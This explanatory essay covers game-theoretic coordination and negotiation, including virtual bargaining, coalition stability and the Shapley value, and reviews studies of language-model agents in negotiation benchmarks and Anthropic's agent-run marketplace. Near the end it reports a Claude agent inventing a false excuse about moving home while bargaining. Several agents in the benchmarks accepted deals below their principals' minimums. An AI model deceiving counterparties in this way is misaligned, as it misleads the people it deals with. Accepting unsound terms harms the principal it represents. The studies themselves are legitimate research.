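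Small changes in what the players know affect what the token means. If the receiver can open only one box, senders go back to marking a banana. If senders know there are two bananas but also know the receiver hasn't been told, they mark the scorpion much less often. A fixed habit of marking the odd one out would not explain either result.

Opponents can use the same reasoning to understand each other. A receiver who expects to be tricked can still see that the token is supposed to mean "banana here", because that is what two cooperating players would mean by it. The receiver must still decide whether to believe it, which is the separate problem of cheap talk.

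### The Boobytrap game

In Hi-Lo, virtual bargaining only has to choose between Nash equilibria. Misyak and Chater designed the Boobytrap game so that it would recommend something that is not an equilibrium. Slides from Warwick Business School, where both researchers worked, illustrate the game with two gangsters who each keep treasure in a safe. Each can do nothing, steal from the other, or pay for a booby trap on his own safe. They choose at the same time. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

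| | Nothing | Steal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 29 |
| **Steal** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | −100, 9 |
| **Trap** | 29, 30 | 9, −100 | 29, 29 |

Without the traps, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Setting a trap loses a gangster 1 point whatever the other gangster does, so doing nothing always scores higher. By standard reasoning, neither gangster will set a trap, both will realise this, and both will steal. Both stealing is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives them 20 points each.

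Virtual bargaining gives a different answer. An agreement to do nothing would give each gangster 30 points, but it isn't feasible, because a gangster who breaks it gains 10 and the other loses 20. An agreement to set traps gives each 29. Either gangster could gain a point by not setting his trap, but that wouldn't hurt the other, so the agreement is feasible. Each gets 9 more than the 20 he would get if both stole, so the product of their gains is 9 × 9 = 81.

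They can do slightly better by setting traps only as often as they need to. If the other gangster sets a trap with probability *b* and otherwise does nothing, stealing pays

40(1 − *b*) − 100*b*,

which is less than 30 when *b* is above 1/14. If each sets a trap just over 7 per cent of the time, neither has a reason to steal, and each averages about 29.9.

Misyak and Chater tried the game on 18 students in a single session. The students saw only numbers and unlabelled buttons, so nothing suggested stealing or traps. They played four smaller versions 20 times each, in random order, and then the full game 10 times. Every game was against a new, randomly chosen anonymous partner, and the students learned the outcome each time. They received £5 plus up to £7 more, depending on the result of one randomly selected game.

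| Player's options | Other player's options | Nothing | Steal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, trap | Nothing, trap | 99.7% | – | 0.3% |
| Nothing, steal | Nothing, steal | 7.5% | 92.5% | – |
| Nothing, steal | Nothing, trap | 86.1% | 13.9% | – |
| Nothing, trap | Nothing, steal | 67.5% | – | 32.5% |
| All three | All three | 69.4% | 8.9% | 21.7% |

Stealing almost disappeared when the other player could set a trap. In the full game, no pair reached the Nash equilibrium in which both steal.

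The drop in stealing is easy to explain without a new theory. When a third of potential victims set traps, stealing loses 5.5 points on average, while doing nothing earns 30. It is harder to explain why anyone gave up a point to set a trap. The students probably didn't do it by random mistake, because they almost never set traps in the version where nobody could steal, although doing so meant losing the same single point.

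But the 18 students played one another repeatedly over 90 games, although they didn't know whom they were facing. Some may have set traps to teach the whole group not to steal. In the two versions that paired a potential thief with a potential trapper, stealing did fall from 23 per cent in the first half of the games to 7 per cent in the second. But fewer than a quarter of players stole the first time they played these versions, and one in nine potential victims already set a trap. The students also set traps much more often than the 7 per cent that the best agreement requires. The experiment is good evidence against the standard prediction but weaker evidence for virtual bargaining in particular.

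### Team reasoning, focal points and level-k

Virtual bargaining is closely related to team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" and plays her part in whatever is best for the team. This explains Hi-Lo, but it leaves open what the team wants and why opponents would think of themselves as a team. Two gangsters who reasoned as a team would do nothing and collect 30 each. Virtual bargaining instead derives the team's aims from what its members would agree to, and it doesn't require them to trust each other.

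The theories can also predict different ways of dividing a gain. Suppose two players get 10 and 1 if they match on one option, 5 each if they match on another, and nothing otherwise. A team that wants the largest total picks the first, which gives 11 rather than 10. Virtual bargainers pick the second because the product of the two players' gains is larger (5 × 5 rather than 10 × 1), and the player offered 1 would not have agreed to the first. A team that also cares about fairness could pick the second too, so this comparison tests team reasoning only if the theory specifies the team's goal.

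In Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, people settle on whatever stands out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York on a given date if they could not communicate. The most popular answer was midday at Grand Central Station. The formal version of virtual bargaining can't explain this, because it considers only payoffs, and every meeting place has the same payoff if both people are there. Misyak and Chater suggest that the two ideas might be combined, since an option that comes to everyone's mind first is easy to agree on. But labels can't explain the Boobytrap results, because the buttons had none and the researchers shuffled the options in the smaller versions.

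Level-k reasoning, in which people predict each other for only a few steps, can explain why players choose High in Hi-Lo. If a level-0 player picks at random, High yields 1 on average and Low yields 0.5, so every higher level chooses High. This weakens Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan's objection that the explanation depends entirely on the level-0 player's habit. The objection is stronger when both matches are worth the same, because a level-1 player then has no reason to prefer either.

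The usual level-k model does not predict how the students played the Boobytrap game. Against a level-0 player, who picks at random, the average payoff is 23.3 for doing nothing, 22.3 for setting a trap and −13.3 for stealing. A level-1 player therefore does nothing, and players at level 2 and above steal. Only level-0 players set traps, and they steal just as often, so the model predicts at least as much stealing as trapping. In the full game, the students set more than twice as many traps as they attempted thefts.

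Several experiments could separate these explanations further. Misyak and Chater propose the first two, and Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues suggest the third:

- **Let a coin decide whether the other player steals.** Nobody can make a bargain with a coin, so virtual bargaining predicts that people will set far fewer traps. People who set traps because they like to see thieves suffer should set as many as before.
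- **Weaken the trap.** Suppose a thief who hits a trap gets 25 instead of −100. Traps then deter stealing only if people set them more than two thirds of the time, and virtual bargaining predicts that they will. If traps are mistakes, they should always be rarer than doing nothing, because they always pay less.
- **Change partners after a success.** Suppose two people have coordinated by both choosing the number 6, and one of them then plays with a newcomer. If 6 simply stands out in her mind, she will choose it again. If she relies on common knowledge, she won't, because the newcomer doesn't know about it.

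### When several agreements are equally good

Bargaining theory offers virtual bargainers more than one solution. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions sometimes select different deals, so two people who imagined different solutions could fail to coordinate. The definition of a feasible agreement isn't settled either. In the economist Kaushik Basu's Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum from $1 to $100. Both receive the lower sum, but if the sums differ, the player who named more pays $2 to the other. A player always gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, so both name $1 in the only Nash equilibrium.

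The theory's prediction for the game depends on which definition of a feasible agreement it uses. The obvious agreement seems to be for both players to name $100. By the 2014 definition, this isn't feasible, because a player who drops to $99 gains $1 and costs the other $3. The Warwick slides use a different test, based on how much each player is sure to get whether the other keeps the agreement or makes the best reply to it. A player who names $100 is sure of $97, and any lower sum would guarantee less, so the agreement is feasible by this test.

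Its supporters reply that people should coordinate badly when no agreement is obvious, which experimenters can test by comparing games with and without communication. When several possible agreements are equally good, people may also learn which one their partner has in mind. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a dice game. In each of 30 rounds, two players decide whether to press a button. If only one presses, that player gets about 7 points and the other about 3. If neither presses, each gets 1, and if both press, each gets nothing.

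In a game studied by Le Pargneux and colleagues, one player is red, the other is blue, and before each round both see the roll of a die with red, blue and yellow faces. They could agree to each press on their own colour, to each press on the other's colour, or to take turns. The researchers modelled a player who watches when the partner presses and adopts the role that fits. This model matched 67 per cent of the choices made by the 118 people in the first experiment, compared with 61.5 per cent for a model of a player who just repeats choices that were rewarded. But by one standard measure, it fit best for only 36 of the 118, so many people were probably doing something else.

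### What people must share, compute and keep to

Taken literally, common knowledge is an endless list of beliefs about beliefs, which nobody can hold in their head. Chater suggests that people instead assume others know whatever they know, except for what is obviously private, such as the names of their relatives. This shortcut works between people because they have similar minds and upbringings. It is riskier for a machine, which may wrongly assume that what is obvious to it is obvious to people.

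Simulating a negotiation could also take an enormous amount of computation. With three boxes and one token, there are six one-to-one codes linking the token's position to the banana's. With ten boxes, there are over 3.6 million. Chater replies that people can avoid searching them all if they search in the same order, so that both find "mark the banana" first. They can also reuse earlier solutions. If two people split the fee equally after one concert, both will expect to do so after the next.

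The hardest objection to answer is that nothing enforces an imagined agreement. Misyak and Chater avoid part of the problem by excluding any agreement that a party could break at the other's expense. As a result, they admit, their theory doesn't explain why people so often cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Even under the agreements they allow, a gangster can save a point by leaving out his trap, and if both do that, both have a reason to steal again. The theory has to assume that people will pass up a small gain when taking it harms nobody, which an agent trained only to maximise its own score would have no reason to do.

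### Building virtual bargaining into machines

Chater defines a social robot as a machine that can join in people's projects as an equal. It would need to know what it and a person both take for granted, work out what they would agree to, and then do its part. He thinks this may require modelling nearly all of human knowledge and thought, and in 2023 he judged that such a robot was still very far off. He grants that a robot that merely seems sociable is much easier to make, since people already have satisfying relationships with babies and pets.

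In *Modelling virtual bargaining using logical representation change*, Bundy, Philalithis and Li (2021) tried this on a small scale with the banana-and-scorpion game. Their program starts with the rules, some background assumptions and a basic code for the token, all written as statements in logic. When the code fails in a new situation, a system called ABC treats the failure as a fault in these statements and repairs them. The repaired code matched what people do in several versions of the game, without the players communicating. This shows that a machine can do the reasoning once somebody has written down what the players share, which the robot in the crowded hall would have to work out for itself.

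Sydney Levine and her co-authors proposed a broader approach in 2025 called resource-rational contractualism. AI systems would approximate the agreements that those affected would reach, using methods that trade accuracy against effort. A system might follow a familiar rule in an ordinary case and simulate a negotiation only when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. This reduces computation, but the system still has to recognise which cases are unusual.

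Language models' training text contains a great deal of what people take for granted, including what happens at conference registration desks, so nobody has to write it down for them again. Chater's account of building a robot plays down this advantage. It is unclear, though, whether the models can tell which parts of this knowledge a particular partner will rely on.

### Language models that cannot talk to each other

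In a 2025 study by Elif Akata and her co-authors, GPT-4 and other models played simple games over many rounds. GPT-4 did well when looking after its own interests was enough, but it coordinated poorly in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The natural solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a partner that alternated. It could predict the alternation correctly when asked, and it coordinated better when it had to make the prediction before each choice. Without that step, it failed to use what it could predict, much like the older models that predicted moves in rock-paper-scissors without acting on their predictions.

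Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as somebody else. The questions came from earlier experiments with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. People had answered under three instructions: to pick any option, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with a partner. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options:

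score = *m* · Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the number of options, *n* the number of participants and *n*ⱼ the number who chose option *j*. If seven of ten people choose the same city from a list of four and the other three each choose a different one of the remaining cities, the score is 1.87. Random choice gives a score of about 1.

The main comparison used seven open models. When told simply to pick, the models agreed with each other more than people did. This is weak evidence of an ability to coordinate, because models can agree just by having similar tendencies. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle of a range while people used a wider variety of cues.

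Reasoning for longer didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the options were shuffled and a partner might see them in a different order. Asking the models to choose what would stand out to people also had little effect. But asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' agreement to the human level or above. The models apparently had the cultural knowledge but didn't use it without the prompt. However, the score measures agreement within a group, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the models would match a person.

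Aharon and colleagues also used a game that is closer to bargaining. Two players see the same discs, which have different values, and each decides who should get each disc without communicating with the other. If they agree about a disc, its new owner receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Any division of the discs is a Nash equilibrium if both players choose it, so the difficulty is choosing the same one. The researchers matched the models' choices with those students had made in an earlier study.

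| Model | Instruction | Model's average payoff | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | None | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | None | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be cooperative | 29.1 | 32.9 |

The larger model left fewer discs in dispute, and Aharon and colleagues count this as an improvement because the two players earned more in total. But nearly all of the gain went to the person. The larger model probably gave up discs that the smaller one would have claimed, so it avoided penalties without earning more for itself. Telling it to be greedy didn't help, since claiming more discs also meant more disputes. The students' choices had been recorded beforehand, so the results don't show how people would play if they knew their partner was a machine that tends to give way.

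## Deals among three or more parties

A second buyer can raise the price of the bicycle without buying it. The seller will take no less than $80 and the first buyer will pay up to $100, so on their own they might settle at $90. Suppose the second buyer would pay up to $95. If the first buyer offers $90, the seller and the second buyer would both do better by agreeing on $92. To rule out any such deal, the first buyer has to pay at least $95, and the second buyer gets nothing.

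With two parties, either can prevent a deal by refusing. With three or more, some may be able to make a deal without the rest, and a group that can do this is called a coalition. What a party can expect then depends on who else is available. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $100 is likely to pay $90, a gain of $10. If a second buyer would pay up to $95, the first will likely have to pay at least that much, so his gain falls to at most $5.

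With three or more parties, a negotiator can also tell different people different things. The seller could tell each buyer privately that the other has offered $97. Each claim is cheap talk, and a buyer can check it only by asking the other buyer. If the buyers talk, they may also form a coalition against the seller by agreeing that only one of them will bid.

### When a division is stable

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla run small building firms and can earn a profit of 100 by doing a job together. None of them can do it alone. A division of the profit is stable if no coalition could leave and earn more for all its members, and the set of stable divisions is called the core. If *x*ᵢ is the share of party *i* and *v*(*S*) is the most that coalition *S* can secure by itself, a division of the whole profit is in the core when

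Σ *x*ᵢ ≥ *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S*,

where the sum runs over the members of *S*.

If any two firms could earn 60 by doing a smaller version of the job, an equal split is stable. Each firm gets 33.3, so any pair already gets 66.7 together and would earn less by leaving.

If any two could earn the full 100, no division is stable, and the core is empty. Starting from an equal split, Ana and Ben can drop Carla and take 50 each. Carla can then offer Ben 60 and keep 40, so both get more. Ana, now left with nothing, can offer Carla 50 and keep 50, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely.

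Let *w* be what any pair can earn. A split of the 100 is stable only if each of the three pairs gets at least *w*. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' shares add up to 200. That total must be at least 3*w*, which puts the threshold for *w* at about 66.7.

When the core is empty, some pair can always gain by breaking a deal, so an agent can't protect the deal by improving its terms. The agent needs a commitment, such as a signed contract, and signing quickly may matter more than getting the best terms.

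### What each party contributes

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide the profit. Each party receives its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds to the profit when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all the possible orders.

Suppose only Ana has a licence, so a pair can earn 60 if it includes her and nothing otherwise. She adds nothing if she joins first, 60 if she joins second and 100 if she joins last. Her Shapley value is the average of these, 53.3, and Ben and Carla get 23.3 each.

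| What a pair can earn | Stable divisions | Shapley values (Ana, Ben, Carla) |
|---|---|---|
| 60, for any pair | Several, including an equal split | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 100, for any pair | None | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 60, only with Ana | Any that give Ben and Carla at most 40 each | 53.3, 23.3, 23.3 |
| 100, only with Ana | Ana takes everything | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 |

In the last row, Ana needs only one partner. If Ben asks for 10, Carla can offer to work for 5, and they undercut each other until neither gets anything. The Shapley value still gives them 16.7 each, because each would be useful if the other were absent. Carla's agent could cite that figure as a fair share, but it shouldn't expect Ana to agree.

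Ben and Carla would do better to bargain as a pair. Ana can't do the job without one of them, so this would be a two-party negotiation over 100. The Nash solution would give Ana 50 and the other two 25 each. But Ana could then offer Ben 30 to leave the pair, so he and Carla need some way to commit to bargaining together.

### How the voting rule divides the gain

In 1989, the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled bargaining under a voting rule. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If the proposal fails, a new round begins.

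Suppose three patient parties are dividing 100. Before anyone knows who will propose, each can expect to get 33.3 on average, so a party votes for any proposal that gives it at least that much. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so it gives 33.3 to one party, gives nothing to the other and keeps 66.7. If the vote has to be unanimous, the proposer must give both of the others 33.3 and keeps 33.3.

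With a discount factor of 0.9, parties lose more by waiting, so each will vote for an offer of only 30. The proposer then keeps 70 under majority rule and 40 under unanimity. The model assumes that parties ignore how others behaved in earlier rounds. In laboratory versions of the game, proposers tend to keep more than an equal share but less than the model predicts.

The voting rule also affects whether being tough helps a negotiator. Suppose everyone knows that Ben refuses anything below 40, while Carla will accept 30. If the vote has to be unanimous, a proposer must offer Ben 40. Under majority rule, the proposer will ask Carla instead, and Ben gets nothing unless it is his turn to propose. An agent that has learned to hold out against one other party can therefore demand too much and be left out of a coalition.

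### Stakeholder games, then and now

The simulated talks about a sports facility, in which tracking the other parties' offers led to more agreements, come from a set of games in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023). The games are based on HarborCo, a teaching exercise from 1985, according to *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025). With the best prompt, GPT-4 reached a deal acceptable to at least five of the six parties, including both veto holders, in 81 per cent of games, while GPT-3.5 did so in 20 per cent.

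Those models are long out of date, and the scores may be somewhat too high. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* found that the scoring program accepted deals up to 10 points below the minimum of the company leading the project, and used an earlier proposal if the company's final one was unreadable. The researchers also ran the games on other models and concluded that the games don't rank models clearly, because a model's performance varied from one game to another.

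In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) adapted the games for newer models. Five parties negotiate over five issues, and the first proposal to get four of the five votes becomes the deal. One party is a saboteur who secretly wants the talks to fail. In the main version, two of the four honest parties have instructions to bargain hard. Every game contains a deal that meets all four honest parties' minimums, and they can pass it without the saboteur's vote.

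The table shows the results over 200 games per model. The last column combines the other two.

| Model | Games with a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum | Games with a sound deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
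| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini made a deal in nearly every game, but in two thirds of those deals at least one party accepted terms worse than no deal. Reasoning slightly reduced the deal rate but more than doubled the number of deals in which no party accepted such terms. These results aren't comparable with GPT-4's 81 per cent, because the newer games always include a saboteur and put every proposal to a vote. All four models tested are also smaller or cheaper versions, so the strongest current models might do better.

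### Why spotting the saboteur was not enough

In the study by Sarker and colleagues, the same parties played 20 games in a row. After each game, some agents rated how much they trusted each of the others, and only these ratings carried over to the next game. In the main version, Grok and Gemini agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in at least 82 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. Having the ratings did not significantly raise the rate of agreement.

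The voting rule helps to explain this. A deal needs four votes, so if the saboteur refuses, a single honest party can block it by holding out for better terms. In one case, a party trusted the proposer but still refused because it thought the others might concede more. In other cases, agents expected the saboteur to refuse and treated the deal as lost, although the remaining four votes would have been enough.

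Agents reached agreement more often when the researchers also told them how to use the ratings in proposing and voting. In a version with only one hard bargainer, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5 per cent without ratings to 68.5 per cent with ratings and advice. With the same advice but random ratings, the rate was 55.5 per cent, not significantly different from the rate without ratings. Gemini benefited less, and in the main version no combination of ratings and advice significantly changed its rate.

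The researchers also tested the quality of the ratings separately from their use. They took ratings that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to agents that had advice. In the version with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the ratings had been formed. The original agents' ratings had been good enough, but those agents hadn't acted on them.

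### Two chances for every offer

A third party can also make an ambitious offer less risky. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, describes a trading game for three players. The game uses two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another. The other two accept or refuse simultaneously, and if both accept, the trade goes to one of them at random.

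The 216 people played 144 games for real money. The researchers then ran the same starting positions with language models and with programs that apply Bayes' rule. Each program estimates the other players' values and revises its estimates after every acceptance or refusal. It proposes the trade that maximizes its own gain multiplied by the probability that at least one other player will accept.

The chance that someone accepts an offer depends on how many possible partners there are. Suppose an ambitious offer would gain the proposer $2 and each player would accept it with probability 0.3, while a modest offer would gain $1 and each player would accept it with probability 0.7. With one possible partner, the ambitious offer is worth $0.60 on average and the modest one $0.70. With two who decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts rises to 0.51 for the ambitious offer and 0.91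 for the modest one, so the ambitious offer is now worth $1.02 on average and the modest one $0.91.

The Bayesian programs made demanding offers that the others often refused, but they achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42 and 45 per cent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models were more generous, sometimes offering five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. They also lost the chance to make better trades later by trading chips away early.

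These percentages measure what all three players gained together, and each kind of player played only with its own kind. The Bayesian programs accept any trade that leaves them better off and assume others will do the same. People may refuse a lopsided offer because it seems unfair, so the study doesn't show that a Bayesian program would do as well against them. The language models date from 2024. The researchers also tried two later ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

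### Bidding and bluffing against several rivals

When several parties compete, money paid to one rival can help that rival bid higher in the next round. This happens in the card game Kuhhandel, sold in English as You're Bluffing!. *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) turned the game into a test for language models. Four players collect sets of four animal cards. A player's score is the total value of the completed sets multiplied by their number, so three middling sets can beat two valuable ones.

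Players get cards in two ways. In an auction, the highest bidder normally pays the player running it and takes the card, but that player can instead pay the bidder the same amount and keep the card. In a trade, a player challenges someone who has the same animal by putting money cards face down. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. If the opponent makes a counteroffer, the two exchange their money, and whoever offered more wins the contested cards. Some money cards are worth zero, so three cards might be worth 150 coins or nothing.

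Müller and Müller tested seven low-cost language models and three simple programs in 242 games. In the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash won 73 per cent of its games, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all players were equal. One of the simple programs came second, ahead of the other six models. It remembers which cards players have shown and estimates how much money each has left, information that the models' prompts also contained.

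The weaker models made errors that the programs avoided. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which came last, sometimes challenged opponents when it had no money, so a counteroffer of 10 coins was enough to beat it. Several models bid more than they had. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else bid. Bidding without competition can't explain the rankings, though, because the second-placed program also did it often.

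Bluffing more often didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Flash bluffed by offering only zeros in 9 per cent of its trades, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 27 per cent for the second-placed program. It judged when to bluff better than the weaker models did, bluffing opponents who had no money for a counteroffer and paying well when a rich opponent wanted the same animal. Pure bluffing also did poorly in an earlier workshop version of *CATTLE TRADE*, which had six leading models and 33 games.

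All seven models ran with low reasoning effort, which may explain some of their errors. The players also can't chat, so the game tests competition among several rivals but gives them no way to negotiate an alliance.

### Deals that bind one step at a time

Large negotiations often proceed through a series of smaller deals, each of which limits what the parties can do next. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents games with this structure. In the simulated games, ten players care about 15 goals, and a player may want a particular goal to succeed or fail. On each turn, one player proposes a deal to another, and any commitments they make are permanent. Some goals advance with each commitment, while others count only when complete, and players receive nothing until the game ends.

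All preferences are public and no language models take part, so the games isolate the problem of valuing a half-finished agreement. The researchers compared three rules:

- **Current value.** A player values the commitments so far at what they would pay if the talks ended now.
- **Optimistic.** A player assumes that the goals it likes will succeed anyway, and so judges a new commitment mainly by the harm it could do.
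- **Pessimistic.** A player assumes that others will carry out harmful plans whenever that threat is credible. It will therefore accept short-term losses to secure progress early.

The table shows the change in the players' total payoff when they negotiated, compared with when each chose its commitments alone. The first three columns are for large simulated games in which the players' interests often clash.

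| Rule | Gains and losses balanced | Mostly losses | Mostly gains | Climate games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | +14 | +6 | +47 | +19 |
| Optimistic | −14 | +12 | −261 | −83 |
| Pessimistic | −34 | −186 | +54 | +27 |

No rule was best everywhere. The figure of −261 is very uncertain, but the pessimistic rule clearly did great damage in games where most goals bring losses. With ten players, two can gain from a commitment that harms the other eight, which probably explains some of these negative totals.

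Valuing a deal at its current worth was the safest of the three rules, but it lost 13 points in games where the researchers planted offers that looked attractive and led to large penalties later. The optimistic rule gained 12 points in those games. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, tested on balanced games, did worse than no negotiation.

The "real negotiation data" in the title are position papers from mock climate talks in which people represented countries. GPT-5.2 turned them into five games. In those games, the pessimistic rule's lead over current value is within the margin of error.

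### Which two-party skills carry over

Inferring preferences remains useful when an agent has more parties to consider. In tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues, prompting GPT-4 to infer what the other parties wanted raised its success rate from 60 to 81 per cent. Checking each offer against the agent's own minimum also remains useful. Without this check, GPT-5.4-Mini accepted unsound deals.

A weak counterparty is less of an advantage in these deals than in two-party ones, where a strong negotiator can often take a larger share. When the company leading the sports-facility project ran on GPT-3.5 and the other parties on GPT-4, success fell from 81 to 50 per cent, and everyone was worse off. One party that can't find an acceptable proposal may leave all the others without a deal.

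Agents must choose partners when a negotiation has three or more parties, and imitating people may be a poor way to do it. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting policy, language model agents played 13 actors based on public records. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included actors from both the American and Chinese sides. When instructed to form coalitions across that divide, they did so in 37 of 72 cases. Keeping to one side may make their forecasts more accurate, since real actors often stay with their usual allies. But an agent looking for the best available coalition needs to consider partners that people in its position usually ignore.

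*Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates the formation of coalition governments in Belgium, argues that training models to be neutral and agreeable makes them poorly suited to staying partisan. A party that readily gives up its programme is a convenient partner, but it may gain little from joining the government.

There is much less evidence on the theory's central question, whether a coalition will hold together. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) cites a survey that calls this branch of game theory "underexplored" for language models. Private messages have also been tested little. The stakeholder games make every message public, and the chip-trading game and *Cattle Trade* have no conversation. Diplomacy remains the main test in which agents can tell different parties different things, and CICERO seems to have won there mostly through planning.

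## Negotiating on another person's behalf

The parties in the stakeholder games received their preferences as a table of scores. A person who sends an agent to sell her bicycle might give it only a few sentences about what she wants. The agent then has to estimate her preferences from those sentences and the buyer's preferences from what he says and offers. It must also decide how much to let the buyer learn about her.

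A mistake about the principal can be harder to catch than a mistake about the buyer. If an agent selling someone's bicycle overestimates what a buyer would pay, the buyer's refusal will correct the mistake. But if the agent thinks the owner would accept $75 when she would rather keep the bicycle than sell it for less than $80, the buyer has no reason to object, and the owner finds out after the sale.

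### Learning what the principal wants

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, distinguishes two ways an agent can fail to learn its principal's preferences. The first is that the principal may be unable to state them fully or consistently. For example, nobody would compare every pair of films in the Netflix catalogue. The second is that the agent may misread what the principal says or make something up.

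Both problems get worse when there are more considerations to weigh. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how soon it sells, while someone buying one may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours, the layout and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to hand over tasks like selling a house more readily than those like buying one.

An agent that is unsure can ask its principal, and Shahidi and colleagues consider knowing when to do so a central design problem. The value of a question, described earlier for interviews, matters here too. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent has an offer of $85. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her minimum is $80 and a 30 per cent chance that she is fond of the bicycle and wouldn't take less than $100. Accepting gains $5 in the first case and loses $15 in the second, for an average loss of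 $1, so without asking, the agent should refuse. If it asks, it can accept only when her minimum is $80, so asking is worth $3.50 on average. At an offer of $95, asking is worth only $1.50 because accepting is probably right anyway, and above $100 it is worth nothing because the offer exceeds both possible minimums.

### A marketplace run by agents

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let agents based on Claude trade their belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Those answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language on the company's chat service and closed deals, without consulting the people they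 represented. Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods, so the agents were trading real possessions, most of which their owners wanted to sell. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

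Some of the deals showed how little the agents knew. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already had. It had judged his taste very accurately, but whether he wanted to buy a snowboard depended on what he owned, which the agent apparently didn't know. As in the café owner's case, a lasting preference is a poor guide to what the person needs this week.

In another exchange, about lending out a dog for the day, an agent made up an excuse for its slow reply, saying that life had been busy because of a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. A human seller might well write such a message, so it is good imitation, but an agent that writes it is telling a colleague something false on its principal's behalf.

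### When one side has the better model

Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time, with the same people and goods, for research only. In two of the four markets, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know the models differed.

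The table shows how results differed for people with Opus. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
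| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The two price differences are about 13 and 12 per cent of the mean price, which was $20.05. They are much larger than the extra 2 per cent that buyers with weaker agents paid in the simulated retail negotiations reported by Stanford HAI. Second-hand goods have no list price, so there may be more to gain by haggling.

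Prices for individual items could differ far more. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid up the price. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

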